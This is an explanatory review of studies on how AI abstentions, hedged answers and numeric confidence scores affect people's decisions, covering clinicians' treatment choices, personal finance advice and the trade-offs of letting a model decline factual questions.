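Developers often assume that when a system abstains, people decide as they would have without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model (not a language model) estimated how likely each of three causes was. For some clinicians, it withheld its wrong estimates and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

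For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without the AI and 50% of the time when they saw its estimate. Withholding the estimate recovered part of this lost accuracy, but clinicians then left conditions untreated that needed treatment significantly more often than they did with no AI. They may have assumed that a withheld estimate meant nothing was wrong, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) also found, using wildlife conservation data, that telling people about a system's decision to defer affects their accuracy.

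An AI's abstentions can change how readily people accept the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that abstained on some. The abstentions were random, and the advice was equally good in both cases. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because they found it less tiring to deal with. Others tended to accept less.

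In both experiments, people still had a set of options to choose from when the AI abstained. Someone who asks a chatbot when the Forth Bridge opened and gets "I don't know" has nothing to choose from, so these results may not carry over to factual questions.

### What each signal costs the reader

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people find words a more natural way to express uncertainty, but that numbers are less ambiguous. The 94 people in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) ranked phrases in a sensible order on average, but a reader who would act on an 80% chance and not on a 60% one needs to know more than the order.

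Numbers can give readers a false sense of precision. A score of "87%" implies that the model can tell 87% from 82%, but its scores may be off by 20 points on an unfamiliar kind of question. The interviews also show that people can interpret the same number differently.

When a model abstains, the reader loses a guess that might have been useful. By the earlier estimate, Claude Opus 4.5 could have correctly answered about nine of every 33 SimpleQA questions it declined. Those nine guesses might be worth having, even along with the 24 wrong ones, if the reader can check a date in seconds, but they wouldn't be if the answer is a drug dose that nobody will check.

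In Kim and colleagues' data, seeing a first-person hedged answer raised accuracy by about 11 points compared with having no AI when the system was right, and lowered it by about 13 when the system was wrong. This suggests that showing the hedged answer rather than abstaining would help if the answer had more than about a 53% chance of being right. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 76%. These estimates are shaky because they combine separate analyses and assume that an abstention has the same effect as having no AI, which was not true of the clinicians.

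None of these studies tested hedges, numbers and abstentions on the same users. Warren and colleagues compared percentages with worded confidence, but they always paired the wording with source icons and measured only perceptions. The studies provide no direct evidence on whether a percentage leads to better decisions than a hedge, or whether either works better than "I don't know" on factual questions. It is also unknown whether adding a tentative guess to an abstention helps people or leads them to rely too much on the guess.
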